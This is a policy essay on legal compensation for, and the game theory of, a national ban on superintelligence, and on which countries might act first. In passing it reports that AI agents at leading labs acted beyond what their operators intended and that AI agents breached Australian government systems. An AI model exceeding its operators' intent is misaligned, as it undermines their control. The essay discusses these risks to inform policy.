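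Germany's Constitutional Court upheld most of the phase-out in 2016 and ruled that it was not an expropriation. But it required a remedy for two kinds of loss: electricity quotas that companies could no longer use, and investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four companies about €2.43 billion, including €1.425 billion to Vattenfall. Vattenfall dropped its arbitration, so the tribunal never ruled on whether the phase-out had broken the treaty.

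Germany paid nuclear companies for specific promises it had withdrawn, not for the profits that nuclear power might have earned. AI developers do not yet have anything comparable to those companies' electricity quotas, but a licensing system could create it. If a regulator licensed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations and Parliament banned it after the first 10²⁵, the developer could claim for the unused two thirds, much as the German companies claimed for electricity they could not produce. Each licence should therefore state that Parliament can end it without compensation.

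Access to arbitration depends on nationality. Britain and the United States have no investment treaty with each other, so an American company could not directly bring such a claim over a British ban. An investor from the United Arab Emirates could, because Britain has had a treaty with that country since the 1990s. Moving ownership to a country with a treaty would probably come too late. Philip Morris tried this before challenging Australia's plain cigarette packaging, and in 2015 the tribunal dismissed its claim as an abuse of process because the dispute was already foreseeable when the company made the move.

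### Weights, a half-built data centre and a lease

A developer has the strongest claim to compensation for its weights if officials seize them for the government's own use. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the government must pay when it takes physical possession of goods as well as land, though it hasn't applied this to digital files. If the law only forbade the developer to use the model, the *Penn Central* test would apply. The loss might be total, but the *Mugler* cases would favour the government, as would the company's weak claim to have expected no regulation. The outcome is harder to predict if the government orders the weights destroyed, because that would wipe out the property but also protect the public. Any payment should reflect how quickly models lose their value as rivals catch up.

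Suppose a data centre has cost $20 billion so far, and a ban on frontier training reduces its value to $12 billion. The owner could still finish it and serve ordinary customers, so the total-loss rule would not apply. The Supreme Court remarked in *Lucas* that even an owner who loses 95% of a property's value might receive nothing. The government would be more likely to owe compensation if the law stopped construction altogether. In 2002 the Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, but it suggested that any freeze longer than a year should be viewed with special scepticism. Germany's experience suggests that the owner would have the strongest claim if the government had encouraged the project with specific promises, although Allied-General had such encouragement and still lost.

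Stationing inspectors permanently at a company's data centres might also count as taking its property. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for part of the year. The Court exempted most health and safety inspections, particularly those required as a condition of a licence. Congress could reduce the risk by making access for inspectors a condition of operating a large data centre.

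A *lease* is mostly a matter of contract. If a developer has 12 years left at $500 million a year, it owes $6 billion whether or not it may train new models. The government would not have taken the lease, and in 1923 the US Supreme Court refused to compensate a buyer whose steel contract became useless when the government requisitioned the supplier's output. English courts rarely release tenants from their leases. In 1981 the House of Lords made a company keep paying for a warehouse it could not use for 20 months of a ten-year lease. An AI company would have an even weaker case for release if it could sublet the building or use it to serve customers.

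### Whether to pay anyway

At least in the United States and Britain, the law would probably let a government pay companies very little for a training ban. The government might still choose to pay more to reduce opposition. Parliament abolished slavery in most of the British Empire in 1833 only after agreeing to pay slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The payment helped the act pass, but it rewarded people for a grave wrong, and the people they had enslaved received nothing.

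Opponents of compensation can similarly complain that the AI companies closest to superintelligence would probably receive the most, even though they had warned of the danger and carried on. Sanders, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, says these companies also used the work of millions of writers, artists and musicians without permission or payment.

A promise of payment could also encourage more investment before the ban. Suppose a company is considering a $10 billion data centre and sees a 30% chance that a ban will make it worthless. Without compensation, the company faces an expected loss of $3 billion and may wait. If the government promises full compensation, the company can ignore that risk and build. A legislature could avoid this by announcing early that it will pay nothing for investments made after a bill is introduced. Payments to lenders or workers who had little control over the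 race would encourage less of this investment than payments to the developers.

Grandfathering can also compensate companies, since OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their best products while start-ups could not train competitors. American civilians, for example, may own only machine guns lawfully registered before a ban in 1986, and guns that once cost around $1,000 now sell for tens of thousands. Suppose a leading AI model earns $10 billion a year and a rival would normally overtake it after six months. Under a three-year freeze, it could earn up to $30 billion instead of about $5 billion, although its developer would lose whatever its later models would have earned.

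This is a good reason to limit the exemption or tax the extra profits, but not necessarily to remove the exemption. If a government withdrew every existing model to avoid favouring the leaders, millions of customers would lose useful tools. A levy on the protected models could instead cover smaller companies' losses. Congress did something similar in 2004, when it ended the tobacco quota system and charged cigarette companies about $10 billion to compensate the growers.

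## Whether moving first helps or hurts the search for a treaty

ControlAI and the sponsors of both bills expect a national ban to bring a treaty closer. Some economists who studied the same question for pollution concluded that a country that acts before the talks weakens its own position and may leave the world worse off. For superintelligence, the answer depends mostly on why the rival is racing. A government racing to win will exploit another country's restraint, but one racing only because it fears losing may be glad to stop.

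### How a first move could help

Any government can say that it fears superintelligence, so a rival will want evidence. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make such statements believable. They can sink costs, by spending money up front that an insincere government would not spend, or tie their hands, by acting so that their own public would punish them for backing down. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal.

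An American freeze on frontier training would stop perhaps $150–185 billion of investment a year. Congress would have to vote to repeal it, although a president could quietly stop enforcing it. The costs would continue for as long as the freeze did. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek calls these instalment costs and found in experiments that they can improve credibility if they are high.

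Politicians seem to read signals this way. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, surveyed members of the Israeli parliament and found that both of Fearon's signals made a country look more resolute. But how credible members found the signals varied with their foreign-policy views. A suspicious leader in Beijing might think an American ban was a trick and that the work was continuing in a military laboratory. The signal would be stronger if the ban clearly bound the Pentagon.

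A first move could also reassure a rival that races out of fear. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine that the United States is about to build a superintelligence. It sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and it considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government that cared only about its own survival would build, because 10% is less than 20%. If China then passed a ban that persuaded Washington the chance that China would build one was only 5%, the same government would stop.

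A law might also strengthen a country's negotiators. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued in the 1950s that a state can make a commitment more credible by removing its own way out. The political scientist Robert Putnam later described treaty talks as a two-level game, in which negotiators must satisfy both the other government and the legislators at home. Negotiators can then refuse a weak deal by saying the legislators would reject it.

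A national law helps negotiators only if it ties them to a demand. A statute that commits America to halt once China accepts inspections gives American negotiators a good reason to insist on inspections. But China has no need to offer anything in return if the statute commits America to halt whatever happens.

Finally, a national law would give the treaty's drafters a text that had already been tried in practice. Katzke and Futerman cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspectors must see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think a halt to superintelligence could largely avoid this problem if states kept their biggest training sites apart from the chips that run military systems. A country that had inspected its own data centres for a year would have a better idea of whether this separation was practical.

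### Hoel's argument about pollution

A country that halts first also gives away something it could have traded, in what Leahy and Alfour call a "leap of faith".

In *Global environmental problems*, Hoel (1991) modeled pollution that crosses borders. Every country benefits from the world's total cuts but pays only for its own, so it stops when a further cut would cost it more than it would gain. If one country goes further, perhaps because its citizens care about the planet, the others suffer less pollution and gain less from further cuts, so they cut a little less. Total pollution still falls, but by less than the first country's extra cuts.

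Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give an example with five countries. When the leader raises its emissions cut from 30 units to 40, each of the other four lowers its cut from 47 to 46, so the total cut grows by six units instead of ten.

Moving first can make the outcome worse if negotiations follow. Each country compares the proposed agreement with what it would get if the talks failed. If one country has already committed to extra pollution cuts, the others lose less from failed talks, so they can hold out for a deal that requires less of them. Total pollution may then end up higher than if the first country had waited.

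The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose the United States and China each run ten dangerous projects. Neither will go below four, and each closes a project only in exchange for one of the other's. If they negotiate first, each closes six. If the United States permanently closes four before the talks, it has only two left to trade, so China closes two.

| | Projects left if talks fail | Projects left if talks succeed |
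|---|---|---|
| Neither country acts first | 20 | 8 |
| The United States closes four first | 16 | 12 |

With these numbers, acting first leaves fewer projects on average if the talks have less than a 50% chance of success. The White House rejected a pause outright in September 2026, so the chance was probably far lower, and acting first would have given up little bargaining power. Acting first looks even better if it makes the talks more likely to succeed. Raising the chance from 20% to 50%, for example, would reduce the expected number of projects from 17.6 to 14.

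Hoel did not consider whether a good example might inspire other countries. Sturm and Weimann tested this with 120 economics students, who played in groups of five. In half of the groups, one student chose first and the others saw the choice. Most of these leaders began near the level that was best for the whole group, but most of their followers took advantage by contributing less. This is a reason not to rely on goodwill. But the experimenters designed the payoffs to reward free-riding, so the result is weak evidence about a race in which free-riding might not pay.

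### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

The tables below show two versions of the race. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is the best outcome a country can get:

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

China gets a higher payoff by racing, whatever the United States does. Its payoff is 12 instead of 10 if the United States halts, and 1 instead of 0 if the United States races. An American ban would therefore reduce the American payoff from 1 to 0 without stopping China.

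The second table uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers for a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Only the payoff for racing alone has changed, from 12 to 2. Each country still races if it expects the other to. But once the United States has credibly stopped, China gets 10 by stopping and only 2 by racing, so a believable ban could raise both countries' payoffs from 1 to 10. With these numbers, China does better on average by stopping if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the United States has stopped.

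Katzke and Futerman think the stag hunt is the better description. They argue that a race to superintelligence would threaten even the winner, through war, loss of control, or a small group using the system to seize power at home. But they concede that when survival is at stake, no realistic commitment would make a state hold back while its rival races. A national law could start the shift to joint restraint, but each country would soon want proof that the other was holding back.

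*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay from 2026, works out where one game turns into the other. Racing alone stops being attractive when the probability of disaster is higher than:

> value of winning ÷ (value of winning + cost of disaster)

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster reaches 10%, and if disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the probability at 10% or more, so even the people building these systems may be in a stag hunt.

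How bad it would be to lose the race affects how much each country must trust the other to halt, but not the switching point. Suppose disaster has a 20% probability and is nine times as bad as winning is good, and each country has an even chance of winning if both race. If losing is as bad as winning is good, China should halt once it is 44% confident that America has halted. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, China needs to be 62% confident. A government terrified of losing might therefore keep racing even though it would prefer a joint halt.

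### Where the pollution comparison fails

A factory's owner profits from polluting, but a country would gain nothing by building a superintelligence that destroyed it. A threat to build one if China refused to sign a treaty would not be credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal. If disaster were certain, halting would never be worse than racing, whatever the rival did. Hoel's objection therefore has little force against a ban on superintelligence alone, provided the government believes that nobody could control it, but it has more force against a freeze on training or data centres.

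Superintelligence also differs from pollution in how the harm adds up. Cutting pollution by a tenth usually reduces the damage, but a single uncontrolled superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Cutting the number of dangerous projects from 20 to 16 may therefore help much less than it seems. A first move that made a complete halt harder to negotiate would be a serious mistake.

Climate research on how other countries react applies better to AI. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to foreign emission cuts into free-riding, the movement of polluting production across borders, and changes in income. AI chips and researchers could similarly move to countries that had not halted. But a rival that raced only out of fear would do the opposite of the countries in Hoel's model, because American restraint would give it more reason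 to stop.

Hoel's result also assumes that every country already knows what restraint costs. Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, shows that a first move can succeed when the costs are uncertain. Suppose all countries face the same costs, and one of them pays to find out that the costs are low. The others won't believe its claim, since it would want them to cut pollution even if the costs were high. But it can make a cut so large that no country with high costs would do the same, and the others then cut more too. Brandt's example of revealed costs is the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. The talks seemed close to collapse until the development of cheap substitutes in the United States showed that a ban was affordable.

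A country that banned superintelligence and still prospered from narrower AI would give other governments evidence that they could do the same. A ban could also reveal how dangerous the technology is. American developers have internal models that Chinese officials have never seen. If American officials examined those models and then shut the projects down at great cost, Chinese officials would learn more from that than from any speech. Chinese developers use broadly similar methods, so the warning would apply to their systems too.

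In Brandt's model, moving first is worthwhile only if costs in different countries are closely enough related. Chinese officials who thought their own developers had better control of their systems than American developers did would learn less from an American ban. Brandt also warns of a "curse" on the first mover. The country that goes first is likely to be the one most optimistic about how others will respond, so it will often be disappointed.

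### Leaders, laggards and small players

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that neglect safety to finish first. In their model, disaster becomes more likely as the number of teams or the hostility between them grows. An American ban would remove several leading teams at once. The danger in the model also rises when teams know more about each other. Inspectors should therefore show that a project has stopped without revealing how close it was to success.

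*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines when a state would gain by pausing. Anthony Aguirre, a co-author, favours a halt. The paper's main case assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and that the winner takes everything. The table applies the paper's formulas to a leader with an 88% chance of winning if both countries behave alike, assuming fairly little uncertainty about the technology.

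| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of a safe win | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.4 times | Races | Races |
| 1.4 to 3.6 times | Pauses | Races |
| More than 3.6 times | Pauses | Pauses |

In the middle row, a leader that holds back gives the laggard a chance to overtake it. In the bottom row, the leader can persuade the laggard to stop by pausing. If the leader raced, the laggard would race too unless a catastrophe were at least about 16 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If the two countries were level and a catastrophe were between about 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as winning would be good, they could end up either pausing or racing together, depending on whether they trusted each other.

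These results support a temporary pause more than a permanent ban. In the model, countries that pause can still build a superintelligence later, with full precautions, and the leader would probably get there first. A permanent ban would take away the leader's chance to do so. It might appeal more to China, which would have less to fear if nobody built a superintelligence than if a pause preserved the American lead.

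A RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, has a similar limitation. It assumes that exactly one country will build AGI, so governments choose only how fast to go. It finds that cooperation becomes more stable when the perceived risks of speeding up exceed the advantage of being first. Another RAND author, Root (2026), concludes in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative existential risks to a model could also create conditions for cooperation.

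A leader that halts might still stop a rival that does not. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. If the threat worked, the United States would lose less by halting while China raced, so it could halt with less trust in China. But a mistaken attack could start a war, and a strict ban on precursors might deprive the United States of the cyber capabilities it needed for sabotage.

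Britain's position is different because its choice would hardly change what either great power stands to gain or lose. A British ban would also be weak evidence that Britain thinks superintelligence is dangerous, since a country that does little frontier training would lose little from a ban even if it thought superintelligence was safe. But Britain would give up very little bargaining power by moving first, because China was never likely to offer much for British restraint. Britain's main contribution would be a law and an inspection system that other countries could copy.

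### Reversible and permanent restraint

In the example with ten projects each, the United States weakened its bargaining position by closing four permanently. If it had only suspended them, it could have offered to make those closures permanent and still traded the other six. But a suspension is also a weaker signal, because it can be reversed.

Two pauses in nuclear testing show how differently a reversible first move can turn out. In June 1963 President Kennedy said the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Less than two months later, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests, but the United States continued testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. It helped Kennedy that both sides already wanted an agreement.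 The Soviet Union could survive 18 months without tests, but a pause that long in AI could eliminate the whole American lead.

The training pause in Sanders and Casar's bill would end once the new department was ready, whatever China did, so American negotiators could not offer to extend it or threaten to end it. Congress could let them do both by making the pause depend on what China does.

### Evidence that would tell the two games apart

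The race between the two countries proves little about whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because countries in a stag hunt also race when each expects the other to. Speeches are weak evidence too. Trump's "whoever wins superintelligence wins" sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, while Xi Jinping has spoken of the risk of losing control, but both leaders could say these things whatever they believed.

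Signing a treaty would not settle the question, since a country that planned to cheat might gladly sign. The inspections a country would accept are better evidence. In a stag hunt, a country that has stopped wants to prove it, so that its rival has no reason to resume. A country that means to cheat wants weak inspections. But an honest country might also refuse strict inspections for fear of spying, so the fairest test would be an inspection that revealed little beyond whether the country had stopped, such as a check on a few civilian data centres.

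Governments also reveal their view of the danger by how they treat their own developers. A government that thought building a dangerous system would harm it even if its rival had stopped might draft a ban in advance or prepare to shut projects down quickly. Neither the American nor the Chinese government is yet preparing for a joint halt, though either might start if it thought the other was serious.

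The best evidence would come from a real slowdown. The United States could, for example, stop all training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for three months and invite China to do the same. A stag hunt would look more likely if Chinese developers postponed large runs and let inspectors confirm it, and a prisoner's dilemma more likely if they ordered more chips and recruited idle American researchers. The United States could lose three months of a lead of perhaps seven. Three months may also be too short for Beijing to decide whether the pause was sincere, so a lack of response would be much weaker evidence than a rush to catch up.

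## Which country could act first

A country is a good candidate to go first if a ban has political support there, could pass quickly and would require little sacrifice. It should also have frontier development to ban and enough influence for other countries to take notice, but a country that meets these last two criteria tends to have more to lose. The United States could stop most of the world's frontier development, but would lose the most by doing so. New Zealand could ban superintelligence with almost no sacrifice, but the ban would get little attention from AI developers in California. A ban is also more likely to influence other countries if the country passing it gives something up, because the sacrifice makes its commitment more convincing.

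According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), no country had a law specifically on superintelligence by October 2026, although there were proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. The table gives rough judgements on six candidates.

| | Political support | Route to a law | Cost | Frontier work it would stop | Influence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
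| Britain | Cross-party minority; government opposed | Quick if ministers agree | Low | Part of Google DeepMind's | Chairs the G20 in 2027 |
| United States | Progressives and some lab staff; president opposed | Slow without the president | High | Most of the world's | Very large |
| China | Depends on the Party leadership | Very quick if leaders agree | High | The closest followers' | Large |
| European Union | Support for binding rules, less clear for a ban | Slow | Moderate | Little | Large market |
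| Australia | Unclear | Quick | Low | Almost none | Mainly by example |
| Netherlands | Unclear | Limited by EU law | Low, unless it restricts ASML | Almost none | Control over chipmaking machines |

### Britain

Supporters of a ban raised the subject in Parliament for months before Sobel's bill. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, told the House of Lords that there might be only five years left to protect humanity from superintelligence (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2026). Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium (Hansard).

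Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP ten minutes to argue for a new law. The timing was good because a day earlier Narayan (2026) had told MPs in *Artificial intelligence update* that AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had acted beyond what their operators intended. The institute had also found that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete was doubling every five months.

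On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to seek a global agreement through the G20. They included 15 former ministers and members of at least four parties (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The range is impressive, but the signatories are only about 5% of the members of both houses. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel describes ControlAI's larger coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians as supporting "binding regulations" on the most powerful AI, so some of them may not want a ban. Sobel also concedes that the bill may not produce an international agreement on its own.

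The government opposed Sobel's bill from the start, which is nearly always fatal to a private member's bill. Its second reading, normally the first debate on a bill's principles, was set for Friday 13 November. On such Fridays, a single objection can block any bill that MPs have not reached by mid-afternoon. MPs probably did not debate Sobel's, since *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate held six days later as the first, although MPs had already discussed Sobel's kill switch in June. Lake, an MP for the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, planned to call for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". A backbench debate cannot force ministers to adopt either, and on 6 December the business secretary still opposed a new law.

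Narayan argues against legislating by saying that Britain has effectively banned superintelligence already. He said at Labour's autumn conference that the country lacks the energy and data centres to build one, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer can train on material it owns or licenses, and one that copies without permission usually risks a lawsuit rather than prosecution. The point about data centres supports Sobel's case more than Narayan's. If nobody can build a superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose very little by banning it, and ministers could still use the ban in negotiations.

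British ministers could act quickly if they changed their minds. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that British embryo law did not cover cloned embryos. The government introduced a bill against human reproductive cloning within a week, and it became law on 4 December. No British company was trying to clone people, so there was no industry to oppose the bill.

That ban did not lead to a treaty. France and Germany proposed one at the United Nations in 2001, but countries disagreed over whether it should also forbid cloning embryos for research. In 2005 the General Assembly adopted only a non-binding declaration. Negotiations on superintelligence could similarly stall over whether to ban precursors too.

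Burnham has so far preferred diplomacy to legislation. In September Lord Goldsmith, who had signed the letter, asked what talks the government was holding about superintelligence. Lord Wood, a Foreign Office minister, replied that the AI Security Institute shares information about frontier models with its foreign counterparts, and that Britain chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. He mentioned no talks about a ban (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

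Burnham went further on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that humans must always keep control of AI. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good. None of these principles bans superintelligence, though one that nobody could control would violate the principle of human control.

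In the transcript published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the prime minister cites the AI Security Institute's warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and describes Britain's part in the G20 as a "convening role". A British ban could give Britain more influence in that role. But the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States and China, so a chair who wants every member to sign may avoid asking for a ban.

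### The United States

S. 5493 has a prominent sponsor in each house of Congress. Sanders has run for president twice, and Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Several employees of leading AI companies also back the bill, including Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who thinks the current path will most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". But Fortune says the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

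Concern about AI crosses party lines. In September Sanders attended a conference on the subject alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Yet two Democratic governors who may run for president in 2028 chose to regulate AI. Wes Moore of Maryland announced a plan to do so, and Gavin Newsom of California ordered faster work on independent oversight of AI companies.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. The elections of November 2026 filled every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate, but Trump remains president until January 2029. If he vetoed a ban, its supporters would need two thirds of each house to override him, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Neither party has held two thirds of the Senate since 1967. A ban before 2029 would therefore need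 either Trump's consent or many Republican votes, whichever party controls Congress.

Casar seems to recognise this, because the "skinny bill" he wants in the new Congress covers only recursive self-improvement, the part he thinks Republicans might accept. Trump could also act without Congress. His administration has already used export controls to end public access to two of Anthropic's models, and a president who came to fear superintelligence could restrain American developers sooner than any legislature.

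California might also act before the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there, so a Californian ban would cover more frontier developers than a ban in any foreign country. But the companies could move to Texas, and Governor Newsom vetoed a far milder bill in 2024.

### What the polls asked

Polls suggest that many voters in Britain and the United States like the idea of a ban. YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and 60% supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

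Both organisations campaign against superintelligence, and their choice of questions affects the results more than the sampling error of about two percentage points. The American figure includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who would never accept it, so it supports a conditional ban better than the permanent one that Sanders and Casar propose. Neither result shows whether people would want their country to stop alone, what they would give up for a ban, or whether the issue would change their vote. Both polls were taken before the incidents of 2026, which may have raised support.

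To test the most important of these points, a pollster could ask a random half of a sample whether Congress should ban superintelligence, and the other half whether it should do so *even if China does not*. If support were 64% in the first group and 30% in the second, more than half of the ban's apparent supporters would really want a treaty.

### China and the European Union

China's leaders could impose a ban faster than any other large government, because they don't have to win a contested vote. In the spring of 2021, China had nearly half of the world's Bitcoin mining, which uses large numbers of specialised chips. The government cracked down in May and June, and by July researchers at Cambridge could detect almost no mining in the country. By September, about a fifth of the world's mining was apparently in China again, much of it probably hidden, and the United States had become the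 largest host. A Chinese ban on training frontier AI models might similarly be quick to impose but hard to enforce fully.

But Bitcoin was a nuisance to Beijing, whereas AI is a national priority. The official remarks quoted in Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) do not commit China to prohibiting anything. The Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Amodei's September essay by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". President Xi has said that AI will "always remain under human control". He may have meant this as a prediction, in which case China needs no ban, or as an aim, which would be a good reason to forbid any system that people could not control. A foreign negotiator could usefully ask which he meant.

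Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act already bans some AI practices, such as social scoring, and the European Commission must consider every year whether the list needs changing. Adding superintelligence to the list would not ban its development, because Article 5 only forbids selling and using the listed systems. The act also exempts research before a product reaches the market, as well as purely military and national security uses. A ban on development would have to change the scope of the law.

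That would take time, because the Commission would have to propose the change, and both the European Parliament and a large majority of member governments would have to accept it. The AI Act took more than three years to pass. Political support is also uncertain. Many European leaders called for binding safety measures before the UN meeting in September 2026, but in 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as France's Mistral. An EU ban would stop little frontier work, but it would bind 27 countries at once and prevent companies from moving a banned project to any of them.

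### Countries with no frontier developer

A country with no frontier lab can ban superintelligence without closing a business or putting anyone out of work. Australia is a plausible candidate. AI agents have breached government systems there, so its politicians have a local reason to act. It also has a record of passing laws before other countries do. In November 2024 its parliament took about a week to ban children under 16 from social media, and Denmark and Malaysia announced similar plans before the ban took effect. Since Australia passed a law requiring plain cigarette packaging in 2011, more than 20 countries have done the same.

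These precedents are encouraging about how laws spread, but a social media ban benefits Australian children whatever Denmark does, whereas a superintelligence ban would leave Australians exposed to a superintelligence built in California. In September the British government used a similar argument to reject a kill switch, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Australia's government also may not want to lead on AI. In December 2025 it chose to rely mainly on existing laws instead of the compulsory rules it had been considering.

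The Netherlands has more leverage. EU law limits its freedom to add its own restrictions on AI development, but the Dutch government controls export licences for ASML's chipmaking machines and already keeps the most advanced ones out of China. To slow American developers, it would have to withhold machines from TSMC in Taiwan. That would be expensive for a small country. It would hurt ASML, which had sales of about €28 billion in 2024, and the United States could retaliate by withholding the American parts the machines need.

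Even a ban with no immediate effect at home could be useful later. ControlAI wrote its *UK ASI Draft Bill* with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, and another country could adopt the text after correcting its errors. Extradition between countries with the same ban would also be easier, so a developer who fled from one to another could no longer count on being safe there.

The main practical benefit of a small country's law would be to deny banned projects a place to move. The most useful small countries would therefore be those with large data centres or plans to build them, such as the United Arab Emirates, Malaysia and Thailand. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in Thailand, a Thai compute register might have exposed the project, though a ban on superintelligence alone would not have covered it. But these countries profit from hosting foreign AI companies,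 so they would have more to lose than Australia.

Countries with frontier labs would not halt superintelligence just because many other countries had banned it. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Bans in countries without frontier labs could fail in the same way unless those countries also denied the leading developers something they needed, such as chips, data centres or customers.
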